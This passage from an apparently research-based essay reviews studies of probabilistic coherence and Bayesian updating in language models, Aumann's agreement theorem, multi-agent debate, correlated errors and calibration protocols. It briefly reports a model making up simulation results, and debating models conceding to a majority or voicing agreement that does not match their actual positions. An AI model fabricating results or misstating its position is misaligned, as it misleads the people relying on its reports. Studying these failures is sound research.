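When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the same contrast in other models. It uses 30 forecasting scenarios to test three rules: the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to one, an event is at least as likely as anything that implies it, and two descriptions of one event have the same probability. With the questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

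Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no persistent representation shared across conversations. A model that can see its earlier answers can choose later ones that are consistent with them, which makes its answers coherent within one conversation. But another conversation may start from a different first answer and arrive at a different distribution.

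A theoretical result in Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) suggests that better text prediction would not remove the conflict between contexts. Suppose half the writers of a model's training text assert a claim, 80% of them formally, and the other half deny it, 80% of them casually. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim probability 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, a bettor can sell one for 80 cents in the formal context, buy one for 20 cents in the casual context, and make 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

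The predictor is right about the text, because style is evidence of who is writing. But a person asking a question can choose its style, and that choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More data and a larger network would only bring a model closer to the perfect predictor. The argument covers models trained solely to predict text. Dragonevskiy concludes that training has to compare answers across contexts to remove the conflict.

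Dragonevskiy also asked small Qwen models the same questions in two formats, Russian with yes-or-no answers and English with true-or-false answers. The average sure profit from betting on one format against the other was 0.151 per unit staked for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 0.021 for 3 billion and 0.064 for 7 billion. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains was higher. The maximum possible profit is 0.5, which requires complete certainty in contradictory answers.

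Within a single format, the two larger models looked nearly coherent, but they also gave most claims a probability close to 0 or 1. A model can pass many coherence tests by giving every claim a probability of 0 or 1, even when nothing justifies that certainty. Low incoherence in a larger model therefore does not always mean that its distribution is sensible.

### What Bayesian updating requires

Another theorem of de Finetti's connects updating with priors. A sequence of observations is exchangeable for an agent if the agent gives any series of results the same probability in whatever order they come. Coin tosses are exchangeable for someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias θ. Their probability for a particular series with h heads and t tails is the average of θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ under their prior for θ, so it depends only on h and t. De Finetti proved the converse, that an agent for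 whom an endless series of tosses is exchangeable predicts them exactly as if it had a prior over the coin's bias.

The martingale property is a weaker condition, which requires an agent's current probability for a claim to equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. An agent that expected to become more confident on average would already have a reason to be more confident. Suppose someone with a uniform prior has seen one head, and so gives heads on any later toss probability 2/3. If the next toss is heads, their probability for heads on the tosses after it will rise to 3/4, and if it is tails, it will fall to 1/2. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Every Bayesian satisfies this condition for any fixed claim, because a probability equals the weighted average of the conditional probabilities that could replace it.

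When the claims are about successive coin tosses, the property also requires the agent to give every future toss the same probability of heads. A Bayesian who thinks the coin's bias towards heads is increasing would give later tosses a higher probability, so a model can lack the property on successive tosses and still update by conditioning.

### Early tests of exchangeability

The best-known negative result is in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). The paper motivates its test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a language model to fill in the other 50, the average prediction for a given patient should be the same whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last, because the results it generates for the other patients contain no new information about the drug.

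Falck and colleagues showed models 50 coin tosses and had them continue the series many times. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 tosses, more models fell outside that range. Most also failed when the data were drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on simulated patient records. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

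Failures over long series are weaker evidence than failures over short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate as a model continues its own output. If the chance of an error is 1% at each toss, the chance of at least one error is 22% in 25 tosses and 63% in 100. The differences between models are harder to explain as random error. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest version of GPT-3. We would expect the opposite order if capability alone made models more Bayesian. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may be responsible.

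Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, but ask how much this worsens their predictions. Suppose a model gives heads probability 0.6 after seeing some tosses in one order and 0.8 after seeing the same tosses in another. If the correct answer is 0.7, averaging the two predictions removes the error. They prove that the expected loss from using a single order equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a non-negative amount due to the model's dependence on order.

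After 256 tosses, the total loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. By comparison, a correct prediction for a fair coin has a loss of one bit. These figures support the view that the errors are noise around Bayesian predictions. But a small loss in bits can correspond to a noticeable error in probability. The smaller model's probabilities were still off by about four percentage points on average, after more evidence than most real questions provide.

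### Evidence expressed in words

Most questions, unlike those about coins, have no known correct answer, so Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models' updates with those their own probabilities require. For instance, a text might end with "My favourite author is", followed by William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the odds a model gave Austen against Shakespeare. They also measured the probability it gave the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" after each name, and divided the probability after Austen by the probability after Shakespeare. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the odds the model should assign when the sentence comes before the text. The researchers compared this result with the odds the model actually assigned.

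A model's probabilities over text can be coherent and still fail this test, because the chain rule for tokens doesn't relate the probability of a text that names the author first to the probability of one that gives the evidence first.

The dataset covered ten categories and yielded 6,460 comparisons for each model. The researchers' main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the required and actual changes in the logarithm of the odds. Some of their results were:

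| Model | Billions of weights | Coherence coefficient | Actual change per unit of required change | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Across all the models in five families, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. This is the clearest evidence that larger models update more consistently. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. Every model moved too little. The best one typically multiplied the odds by about 2.7 when its own probabilities required it to multiply them by 8, and about a quarter of its updates went the wrong way. The study covered only models with at most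 15 billion weights and no further training after text prediction.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's initial confidence predicts how that confidence changes as the model reasons. They used a second model to judge the confidence at the beginning and end. If claims that start at 80% end at 85% on average, and claims that start at 20% end at 15%, the slope of the change against initial confidence is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. Under the martingale property, the slope should be zero. The researchers found that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, on forecasts, on value-laden questions and on whether a conference would accept a paper.

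A positive slope in this test can come from poorly calibrated initial probabilities as well as from faulty updating. The martingale property concerns the changes an agent itself expects, while the slope measures the changes that occur. For example, if 90% of the claims to which a Bayesian assigns 80% probability are true, the evidence it sees will usually raise its confidence in them.

A third test uses only a model's own answers as evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers visible. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it does not access immediately. Training it to give the settled probabilities from the start greatly reduced the drift.

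There is reason to doubt that the model had the settled distribution before the series began. On one set of common-sense questions, answers from the settled distribution were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model was asked directly. The settled distribution reached 78% only when the researchers began the series with five answers the model had given when asked directly, so the result depended on the starting point. As with chains of lifespan predictions, a process can settle on a stable distribution that is not the model's prior.

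### Calculating posteriors and learning them

Recent models can update almost perfectly under some conditions. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave models a prior and all the other probabilities they needed. By the end, models that had to answer immediately gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian did. Models that could reason before answering came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote the simulation and did about as well as the ideal Bayesian.

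These results show that a lack of mathematical ability no longer explains the failures of the best models. But the researchers supplied a prior in the prompt, and a model can calculate what follows from a prior it doesn't hold, so the results don't show that the models have priors of their own.

The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions using their own estimates of the likelihood of each answer. When allowed to reason, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten questions. This is closer to the model having its own distribution, although the test started with equal probabilities for every animal and the conversation contained a record of the evidence.

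Training can also build a distribution into the weights. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights and then sees which the user prefers. One version had been trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations and another on the user's actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version.

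Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes, simple formulas fitted to estimate something from a network's internal activity. They could estimate the Bayesian-trained model's probabilities for the user's preferences from its middle layers. When they altered the activity there to represent different preferences, the model's recommendations usually changed to fit the new beliefs, while the other version's did so barely more often than chance. Calculating the best recommendation from the Bayesian-trained model's estimated beliefs raised its agreement only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from its beliefs rather than from how it used them.

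This is the best evidence that a trained network can contain something that works like a prior. But it applies to one narrow task, and the trainers chose the distribution.

Dragonevskiy tried a more general method, which penalises a model whenever a bettor could make a sure profit from its answers. At first, half the runs produced useless models, some of which gave everything a probability of 0.5. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities mostly solved this. The median profit from betting on a claim and its negation then fell from 0.237 to 0.0015, with no loss of accuracy on facts. The average profit from betting across formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041, so answers in different formats still conflicted, but less than before.

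### Noise or fresh construction

One interpretation of these results is that a model has an underlying distribution, and that incoherence is noise that larger models and better training reduce. The improvement with size in Imran and colleagues' study supports this, as do the link between coherence and accuracy and the small losses that Chlon and colleagues measured. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds evidence from inside the network, using probes to estimate how 12 models classified statements as true, false or neither, both alone and given another statement. The estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but making them so typically took only a small adjustment, with medians from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects. Some of this near-coherence may come from the probes, which the researchers trained on consistent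 labels.

Alternatively, a model may construct its answers anew for each prompt. The strongest evidence for this is the contrast between answers given in one conversation and answers given in separate ones, and the effect of irrelevant notes. Random variation cannot explain much of the incoherence, at least in GPT-OSS-120B, because when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question five times, 95% of its answers were identical. Averaging the repeated answers made them only slightly more coherent.

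A defender of the first interpretation could treat the wording of a prompt as the source of noise and average over many wordings. This can give coherent probabilities at one time, but not coherent updating. Suppose a model gives every toss of a coin a 90% chance of heads under one wording and 10% under another, whatever has happened before. The average for the first toss is 50%, and it is still 50% after a head because neither answer changes. But the averaged distribution gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so conditioning it on the first head gives a second head a probability of 0.41/0.50, or 82%, rather than 50%.

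On present evidence, general-purpose models seem to construct their answers to separate questions afresh, though their size and training can make those answers more regular. The exceptions are tasks for which someone has trained a distribution into the model or written one into the prompt. For other tasks, a single conversation is a better candidate than a whole model for an agent with a prior, because answers within one conversation come closest to fitting a single distribution.

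## Whether the theorem applies to two language models that disagree

If general-purpose models construct most of their answers afresh, a disagreement between two of them may not be a disagreement between posteriors. Konigsberg goes further in a draft paper, arguing that Aumann's theorem cannot apply to language models because they have no beliefs, and that their disagreements therefore provide no information about the world.

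### Konigsberg's argument

Language models seem at first to meet Aumann's conditions better than people do. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which resembles a common prior, and each computes its output by a fixed procedure, which resembles consistent inference. When developers have several models debate a question, they add each model's answer to the others' prompts, which resembles an exchange of posteriors.

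Konigsberg thinks these resemblances are superficial. A model's weights are the nearest thing it has to a prior, because they are fixed before any evidence arrives in the prompt and determine how the model will respond to it. Two models with different weights therefore have different priors, even if they learned from identical text. Even with fixed weights, a model can give contradictory answers to two wordings of the same question. The models see each other's outputs, but this helps the theorem apply only if those outputs are posteriors.

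The draft considers three explanations of why models disagree:

- Different priors: the models start from different assumptions, like people from different backgrounds.
- Bounded rationality: the models lack the computing power or memory to work out what their information implies.
- No beliefs: the models have no opinions that could conflict.

Konigsberg accepts that training and computing limits make a difference, but thinks it is more fundamental that models have no beliefs. A model assigns probabilities to strings of text, not to claims about the world. It may write "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" only because that is a likely continuation of the prompt. A model also computes each answer anew instead of holding a belief until evidence changes it, so when it seems to change its mind in a debate, only its input has changed. Finally, a belief belongs to someone who acts on it and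 has a stake in the outcome.

Konigsberg argues that even if models had beliefs, they would lack private information. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same information, and two different models differ in how they turn inputs into outputs, not in what they have observed. The draft therefore distinguishes genuine disagreement from pseudo-disagreement. In genuine disagreement, agents with a common prior have different posteriors because they have learned different things, so each can use the other's posterior to rule out states. In pseudo-disagreement, two models compute different output distributions from the same input, or two samples happen to differ. If you hear that another model gave a different answer, you then learn only about that model, not about the question.

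In a draft, Konigsberg concludes that debates and polls among models lack what makes human disagreement valuable, but sees two uses for them. Sampling many answers may turn up a correct one that the model rarely gives, and a wide spread of answers may show that a question is hard or ambiguous.

### Whether the weights are a prior or a posterior

The weights are a prior if we start from the moment the prompt arrives. But they depend on training text that came from the world, so if we start before training, that text is evidence and the weights hold something closer to a posterior.

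Suppose one model's training text ends in June and another's ends in December, and an election took place in September. When asked which of two candidates won, the June model gives each 50%, while the December model gives the winner 99%. This is pseudo-disagreement by Konigsberg's definitions, because the two models compute different outputs from the same question. Yet anyone who hears the December model's answer learns who probably won. The different weights do not rule out a common prior, just as two people who have each tossed a coin can share a prior and still reach estimates of 2/3 and 1/3. The draft's claim that the common-prior condition "fails trivially" for distinct models holds only if the weights are the prior.

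In reply to a similar objection, Konigsberg says that differences between models are information about the models, not about the world. But in Aumann's theorem, too, agent 2's posterior of 1/3 is first a fact about agent 2. It is evidence about the state because agent 2's posterior would have been different in some other states. The December model's answer is evidence about the election for the same reason. The draft also remarks, correctly, that a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold, but we can still learn the temperature from it.

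Treating the weights as a posterior also has limits, because evidence is not the only thing that shapes them. The random starting weights carry no information about the election, just as a gene for optimism carries none about whether a drug works. Training that rewards cautious answers can lower a stated probability without adding any information. Experiments on small networks support the idea that training approximates conditioning, but only roughly. Two models could therefore have a common prior, but nothing yet shows that they do.

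### Sampling noise and belief

Suppose two copies of a model each answer "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. If each independently writes one answer, the answers will differ 42% of the time. But Aumann stated the theorem for posteriors, and if these probabilities are posteriors, both copies have a posterior of 0.7 for "yes". This kind of disagreement disappears when we compare the copies' whole distributions instead of single answers.

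Chance still has some effect, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on the reasoning they happened to write. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model that have reasoned differently can therefore have different distributions, even though neither has observed anything the other has not. This cannot happen to Aumann's agents, because they already know everything that follows from their information.

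The theorem needs only probabilities, not beliefs in any richer sense, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have such beliefs. Interpretationists, such as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it is rational and has them. Others look for beliefs inside the network. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, cites evidence that language models form internal models of their surroundings, such as the state of a game board. It counts an answer as a belief if the model answers related questions consistently, which larger models do more often. Sceptics such as Konigsberg reply that an internal state that tracks the truth need not be a belief, and that a model's output need not report it.

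Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist idea. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social-science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, offers of bets and decisions with stated costs. They inferred a single number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. For those models, the answer to a plain request for a probability predicted almost as well as all the other answers together.

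In these results, a capable model's stated probability predicts what the model will choose, which is evidence that the number is more than plausible text. But each test concerns a single yes-or-no question, so a model could do well and still give incoherent probabilities to related events, or fail to update by conditioning.

Researchers also disagree about whether a belief would belong to the model, to a single conversation or to a persona the model adopts. The answer affects what counts as the prior when two models disagree.

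### Three pairs of models

When two copies of one model have different documents in their prompts, their common prior is the distribution the shared weights give before either copy sees a document. The documents are private information in exactly Aumann's sense, and Konigsberg's argument about identical prompts does not apply. Because the copies have the same weights, the assumption that they update by conditioning is likely to fail before the common-prior assumption does. A model's probabilities in separate conversations often fit no single distribution, so each copy may depart from the shared prior in a different way.

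Two models can have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. If the weights are the prior, the models have different priors and the common-prior condition fails. If the weights come from conditioning on the data, the models share a prior (the distribution over functions before training) and all their evidence. Two ideal Bayesians with the same prior and evidence would have the same posterior. But each network computes a single function rather than that posterior, so their answers can differ even though neither has evidence the other lacks.

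Models from different developers usually have different architectures, so they have different distributions over functions before training. Their construction therefore gives them no common prior, whichever way we treat the weights. They may have private information, such as licensed text or more recent news. But neither can tell how much evidence the other's number is based on, just as the two people who each tossed a coin an unknown number of times could not.

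A common prior doesn't require a shared history, though, and an experimenter could find out from two models' posteriors whether they have one.

### A test for a pair of models

The experimenter first chooses a few facts that define a small state space, and decides which of these facts each model will learn. The experimenter then gives each model every version of what it might learn, each in a separate prompt, and asks each time for its probability distribution over the states. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program can check whether each model's answers are coherent. A second linear program then looks for a common prior or, if there is none, for a bet that both models would accept whatever they had learned.

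Suppose two models are given different facts about a town. Model 1 is told whether the air pressure fell there yesterday. It gives rain a probability of 3/5 (odds of 3 to 2) if the pressure fell and 1/5 (odds of 1 to 4) if it did not, so a fall in pressure multiplies the odds of rain by 6. Model 2 is told whether it rained there yesterday. It gives a fall in pressure a probability of 3/4 if it rained and 1/3 if it did not, so rain also multiplies the odds of a fall by 6.

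For two yes-or-no facts with no probabilities of 0 or 1, a common prior exists exactly when these two multipliers are equal, because they are equal in any joint distribution. Here the prior gives probability 0.3 to a fall with rain, 0.2 to a fall without rain, 0.1 to rain without a fall, and 0.4 to neither.

If model 2 had instead given a fall a probability of 1/2 on a dry day, its multiplier would have been 3. There would be no common prior, and both models should accept this bet:

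| State | Payment to model 1 | Payment to model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure fell, rain | $10 | −$10 |
| Pressure fell, dry | −$12 | $12 |
| No fall, rain | −$35 | $35 |
| No fall, dry | $10 | −$10 |

Model 1's expected gain is $1.20 if the pressure fell and $1.00 if it did not. Model 2's expected gain is $1.25 if it rained and $1.00 if it did not. But Hellman's prior distance between the models is only 0.05, so they could never openly disagree about an event by more than five percentage points.

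If both models are copies of the same model, testing for a common prior amounts to testing that model's coherence. The test shows whether its probability of rain given the pressure fits its probability of a fall in pressure given the rain.

A test that requires fewer questions is to give both models the same context and check whether they assign the same probabilities (local consistency). This test doesn't show how the models would respond to different evidence.

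Nobody appears to have published either test for a pair of models. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models one at a time, but they asked every model the same questions about the same stock histories, so their data would already allow the quicker comparison.

Rewording is a serious problem for both tests. In separate chats, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027. It gave a probability of 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" and 10% to the death toll reaching "four figures". A model whose answers differ by seven percentage points between wordings could easily seem to disagree with another model. In the weather example, a rewording that moved model 2's answer for a dry day from 1/3 to 1/2 would leave the models with no common prior.

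The experimenter should therefore use many wordings, and count a difference between two models only if it is larger than the differences among each model's own answers across those wordings. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became slightly less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it which company a stock belonged to, and much less coherent when they added a news headline. This can be a problem because testing for a common prior requires giving the models information of this kind.

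### Agents that hold different facts

Some experiments in 2026 gave copies of a model different evidence, which is the situation Aumann considered. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, told three copies of a Qwen model about separate sensors on a machine. Each sensor was right 70% of the time, and all three copies also saw the result of an inspection. The copies reported their probabilities, and a program combined them by Bayes' rule, counting the inspection only once. The result matched the correct posterior exactly for all 32 patterns of evidence, with both sizes of Qwen tested.

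Leaving out the inspection shows what the copies' disagreement contributes. If a fault is as likely as not beforehand and all three copies give it a probability of 70%, the combined probability is 93%. If one copy gives 30% instead, the combined probability is only 70%. The dissenting copy has provided information about the machine, so this disagreement is genuine by Konigsberg's own definition.

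Probabilities do not always reveal so much. In another task, one copy knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew what the company had delivered. Like two people who each see one of two coins, each copy could put the probability of a match at 50% whatever it knew. Combining the copies' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the facts gave it in all 60. Chu and Shen found that the Qwen models' separate probabilities were correct, so the reports had left out information needed to tell whether the order and delivery matched.

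Reporting only a decision can hide even more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which Alice holds two facts and Bob holds one. In one case, Alice gives an action a 70% chance of being right. Bob's fact lowers this to 55%. Once Alice can infer Bob's fact, her second fact becomes relevant and lowers the chance to 45%, so they should reject the action. If they say only which action they prefer, both recommend this one every time because 55% is still more than half, and Alice never learns Bob's fact. They agree on the wrong action, although the agreement itself is what the theorems about decisions lead us to expect.

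Shi and colleagues also gave two copies of a model different halves of the same maze and had them work out the route together. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves until the researchers calibrated the probabilities. Two of the models also exchanged full written responses and almost never solved a maze that way, although one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. The copies could not reliably pass on or use their private information.

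### Debate and voting

Most debates between models involve no private information. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer the same questions. In some runs the copies saw one another's answers and revised their own before voting, and in others they voted straight away. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was:

| Model | One copy | Two rounds of debate, then a vote | Vote without debate |
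|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little. They model each copy as treating the others' answers as extra evidence and adding them to its own tally. If every copy has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it receives are right, so its expected confidence in the right answer stays at 60%. This fits Aumann's framework, because copies with the same evidence gain no information from each other's posteriors.

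The success of voting is harder to reconcile with Konigsberg's claim that we learn nothing about the world from differences between samples. Voting picks the most common answer without checking any of them, so it doesn't work by finding a rare correct one. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of its yes-or-no questions and 55% of the time on the other half, and we cannot tell which half a question is from. A single answer is right 75% of the time. If a second copy gives the same answer, the chance that it is right rises to 85%, and if the second copy disagrees, it falls to 50%. Konigsberg grants that a spread of answers indicates a difficult question, and learning this should change how much we trust the answer.

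Debate can beat voting under other conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Hu and colleagues that requires at least one agent to start with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, which the others can then build on. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, no copy has anything special to contribute.

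Models' statements in a debate are also a poor guide to their posteriors. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), small groups of models discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, when instructed to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet a model's final choice was the same as its first in over 92% of comparisons.

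*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied models that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models tested, some of the copies that gave in still internally represented the premise behind their original answer. Debaters can therefore express disagreement without changing their positions, or give the same answer while some still represent the premise behind an earlier one.

### Why agreement between related models is weak evidence

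Aumann's theorem guarantees that posteriors will be equal under certain conditions, but not that they will be accurate. Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence will agree even if the prior is bad, so their agreement gives an onlooker no more reason to trust them than either one alone would. A second opinion is further evidence only if it could have differed from the first for reasons connected with the truth.

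Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the second model repeats the first model's answer half the time, the figure is 86%. If it always does so, the figure is 80%, the same as for one model.

Real models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, which is at least roughly double the baseline rate. Errors coincided more among more accurate models, so better models may be less useful as checks on each other.

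*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of what the models knew together, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about as often.

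Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found some wrong answers that both gave with high confidence. The sample was too small to establish how often this happens. Shared training text could explain such errors, but so could common misconceptions or badly written questions.

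Konigsberg is therefore right that agreement among models is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent experts. The reason does not depend on whether models have beliefs, since it also applies to people who all learned from the same textbook. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) makes a similar point about a single model that checks its own work. The model's repeated answers come from closely related distributions, so they may agree because the answer is familiar, whether or not it is true.

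## Calibration in place of a common prior

Aumann's theorem applies once two people's posteriors are common knowledge, but leaves open how long a conversation would take to make them so. Research on this question led to a different kind of agreement theorem, in which the parties need no prior because they check their predictions against the same outcomes.

### Agreement by conversation

In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis considered two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their current posteriors for an event. After each announcement, the listener either rules out some states or learns nothing new. If there are finitely many states, both people must eventually stop learning from the announcements. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. In Aumann's four-state example, this process takes two announcements.

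This argument allows the conversation to grow with the number of states, and n yes-or-no facts make 2ⁿ states. Aaronson proved that approximate agreement is still fast, though he initially suspected that honest, rational people might disagree because they would never have time to finish talking. Two people agree within ε with probability 1 − δ if, under their common prior, the probability that their posteriors differ by more than ε is at most δ. Reaching this agreement takes at most 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For example, two people will agree to within 25 percentage points, with probability 75%, after at most 64 messages.

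The proof follows the average of the squared posterior, weighted by the prior.

1. Alice announces her posterior and Bob updates his. Bob now knows Alice's number and perhaps more, so his possible new posteriors average out to her number. Suppose Alice says 0.5, and Bob's own evidence takes him to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability.
2. Spreading numbers out around the same average raises their average square by the average squared gap. Here it rises from 0.25 to 0.34, and the increase of 0.09 is 0.3².
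3. Until the two agree, the gap is more than ε with a probability of more than δ. Each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε².
4. No posterior can exceed 1, so the average square cannot exceed 1 either. The conversation can contain at most 1/(δε²) messages before they agree.

The number of states never appears. The common prior enters in step 1, because Bob's new posteriors average to Alice's number only if the average uses the same distribution that Bob conditions. Aaronson shows how strong this assumption is with an example in which Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. Alice should expect her reply to move Bob, on average, to 90%. With different priors, she has no reason to expect this. The two people with different priors about a coin remain at 1/2 and 3/4 however long they talk.

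The probability 1 − δ also comes from the shared prior, so the theorem shows only that both people expect to agree. Aaronson notes that it is hard to prove anything if the shared prior is wrong about the world, since the truth may lie in states that both people consider extremely unlikely. The calculations are also difficult, because each person has to condition a distribution over every state. Aaronson devised a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate the conversation by sampling states, but it takes too long to be practical.

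### Conversation calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with a requirement on each party's track record. Its example is a doctor and a predictive model that assess the same patients. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

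A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so that 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. Conversation calibration requires this match separately for each round of a conversation and for each number the other party has just stated. Take all the patients for whom the model opens with 60% and the doctor replies 80%. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 80% of these patients turn out to have the disease. In symbols, for every round and every pair of numbers v and v′,

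Σ (v − yₜ) = 0.

The sum is over the cases in which the party says v in that round just after hearing v′, and yₜ is 1 if the event happens in case t and 0 otherwise.

The conversation works as follows:

1. A new case arrives. The model sees some facts about it and the doctor sees others.
2. The model states a probability.
3. The doctor states a probability. If it is within ε of the model's, the conversation ends.
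4. Otherwise the model states a new probability, and the two continue to take turns until one comes within ε of the other's last number.
5. Both learn the outcome, which they can use to correct their later predictions, and move on to the next case.

Collina and colleagues proved that if both parties are conversation-calibrated, all but a fraction δ of the conversations end within 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The proof uses squared error where Aaronson's uses conditioning. Suppose that for each of 100 patients, the model predicts a 60% chance of disease and the doctor replies 80%, and that 80 of the patients have the disease. The model's average squared error is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20, and the doctor's is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between their predictions. In general, replacing a prediction v′ with v reduces the average squared error by (v −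 v′)² whenever v is the actual frequency.

If more than a fraction δ of the conversations continue after a given round, the last two predictions in each of those conversations differ by at least ε, so the average squared error over all conversations falls by at least ε²δ in that round. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

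The proof by Collina and colleagues is close to Aaronson's. Both use the fact that, for a calibrated forecaster, the average squared error and the average squared forecast add up to a constant. But Aaronson averages over a prior, while Collina and colleagues average over cases that have occurred.

Real forecasters are only roughly calibrated. Allowing for this raises the limit to 2/(ε²δ) rounds, and the guarantee then needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that means 2,000 rounds and around a billion cases. These are worst-case figures, and an actual doctor and model might agree much sooner.

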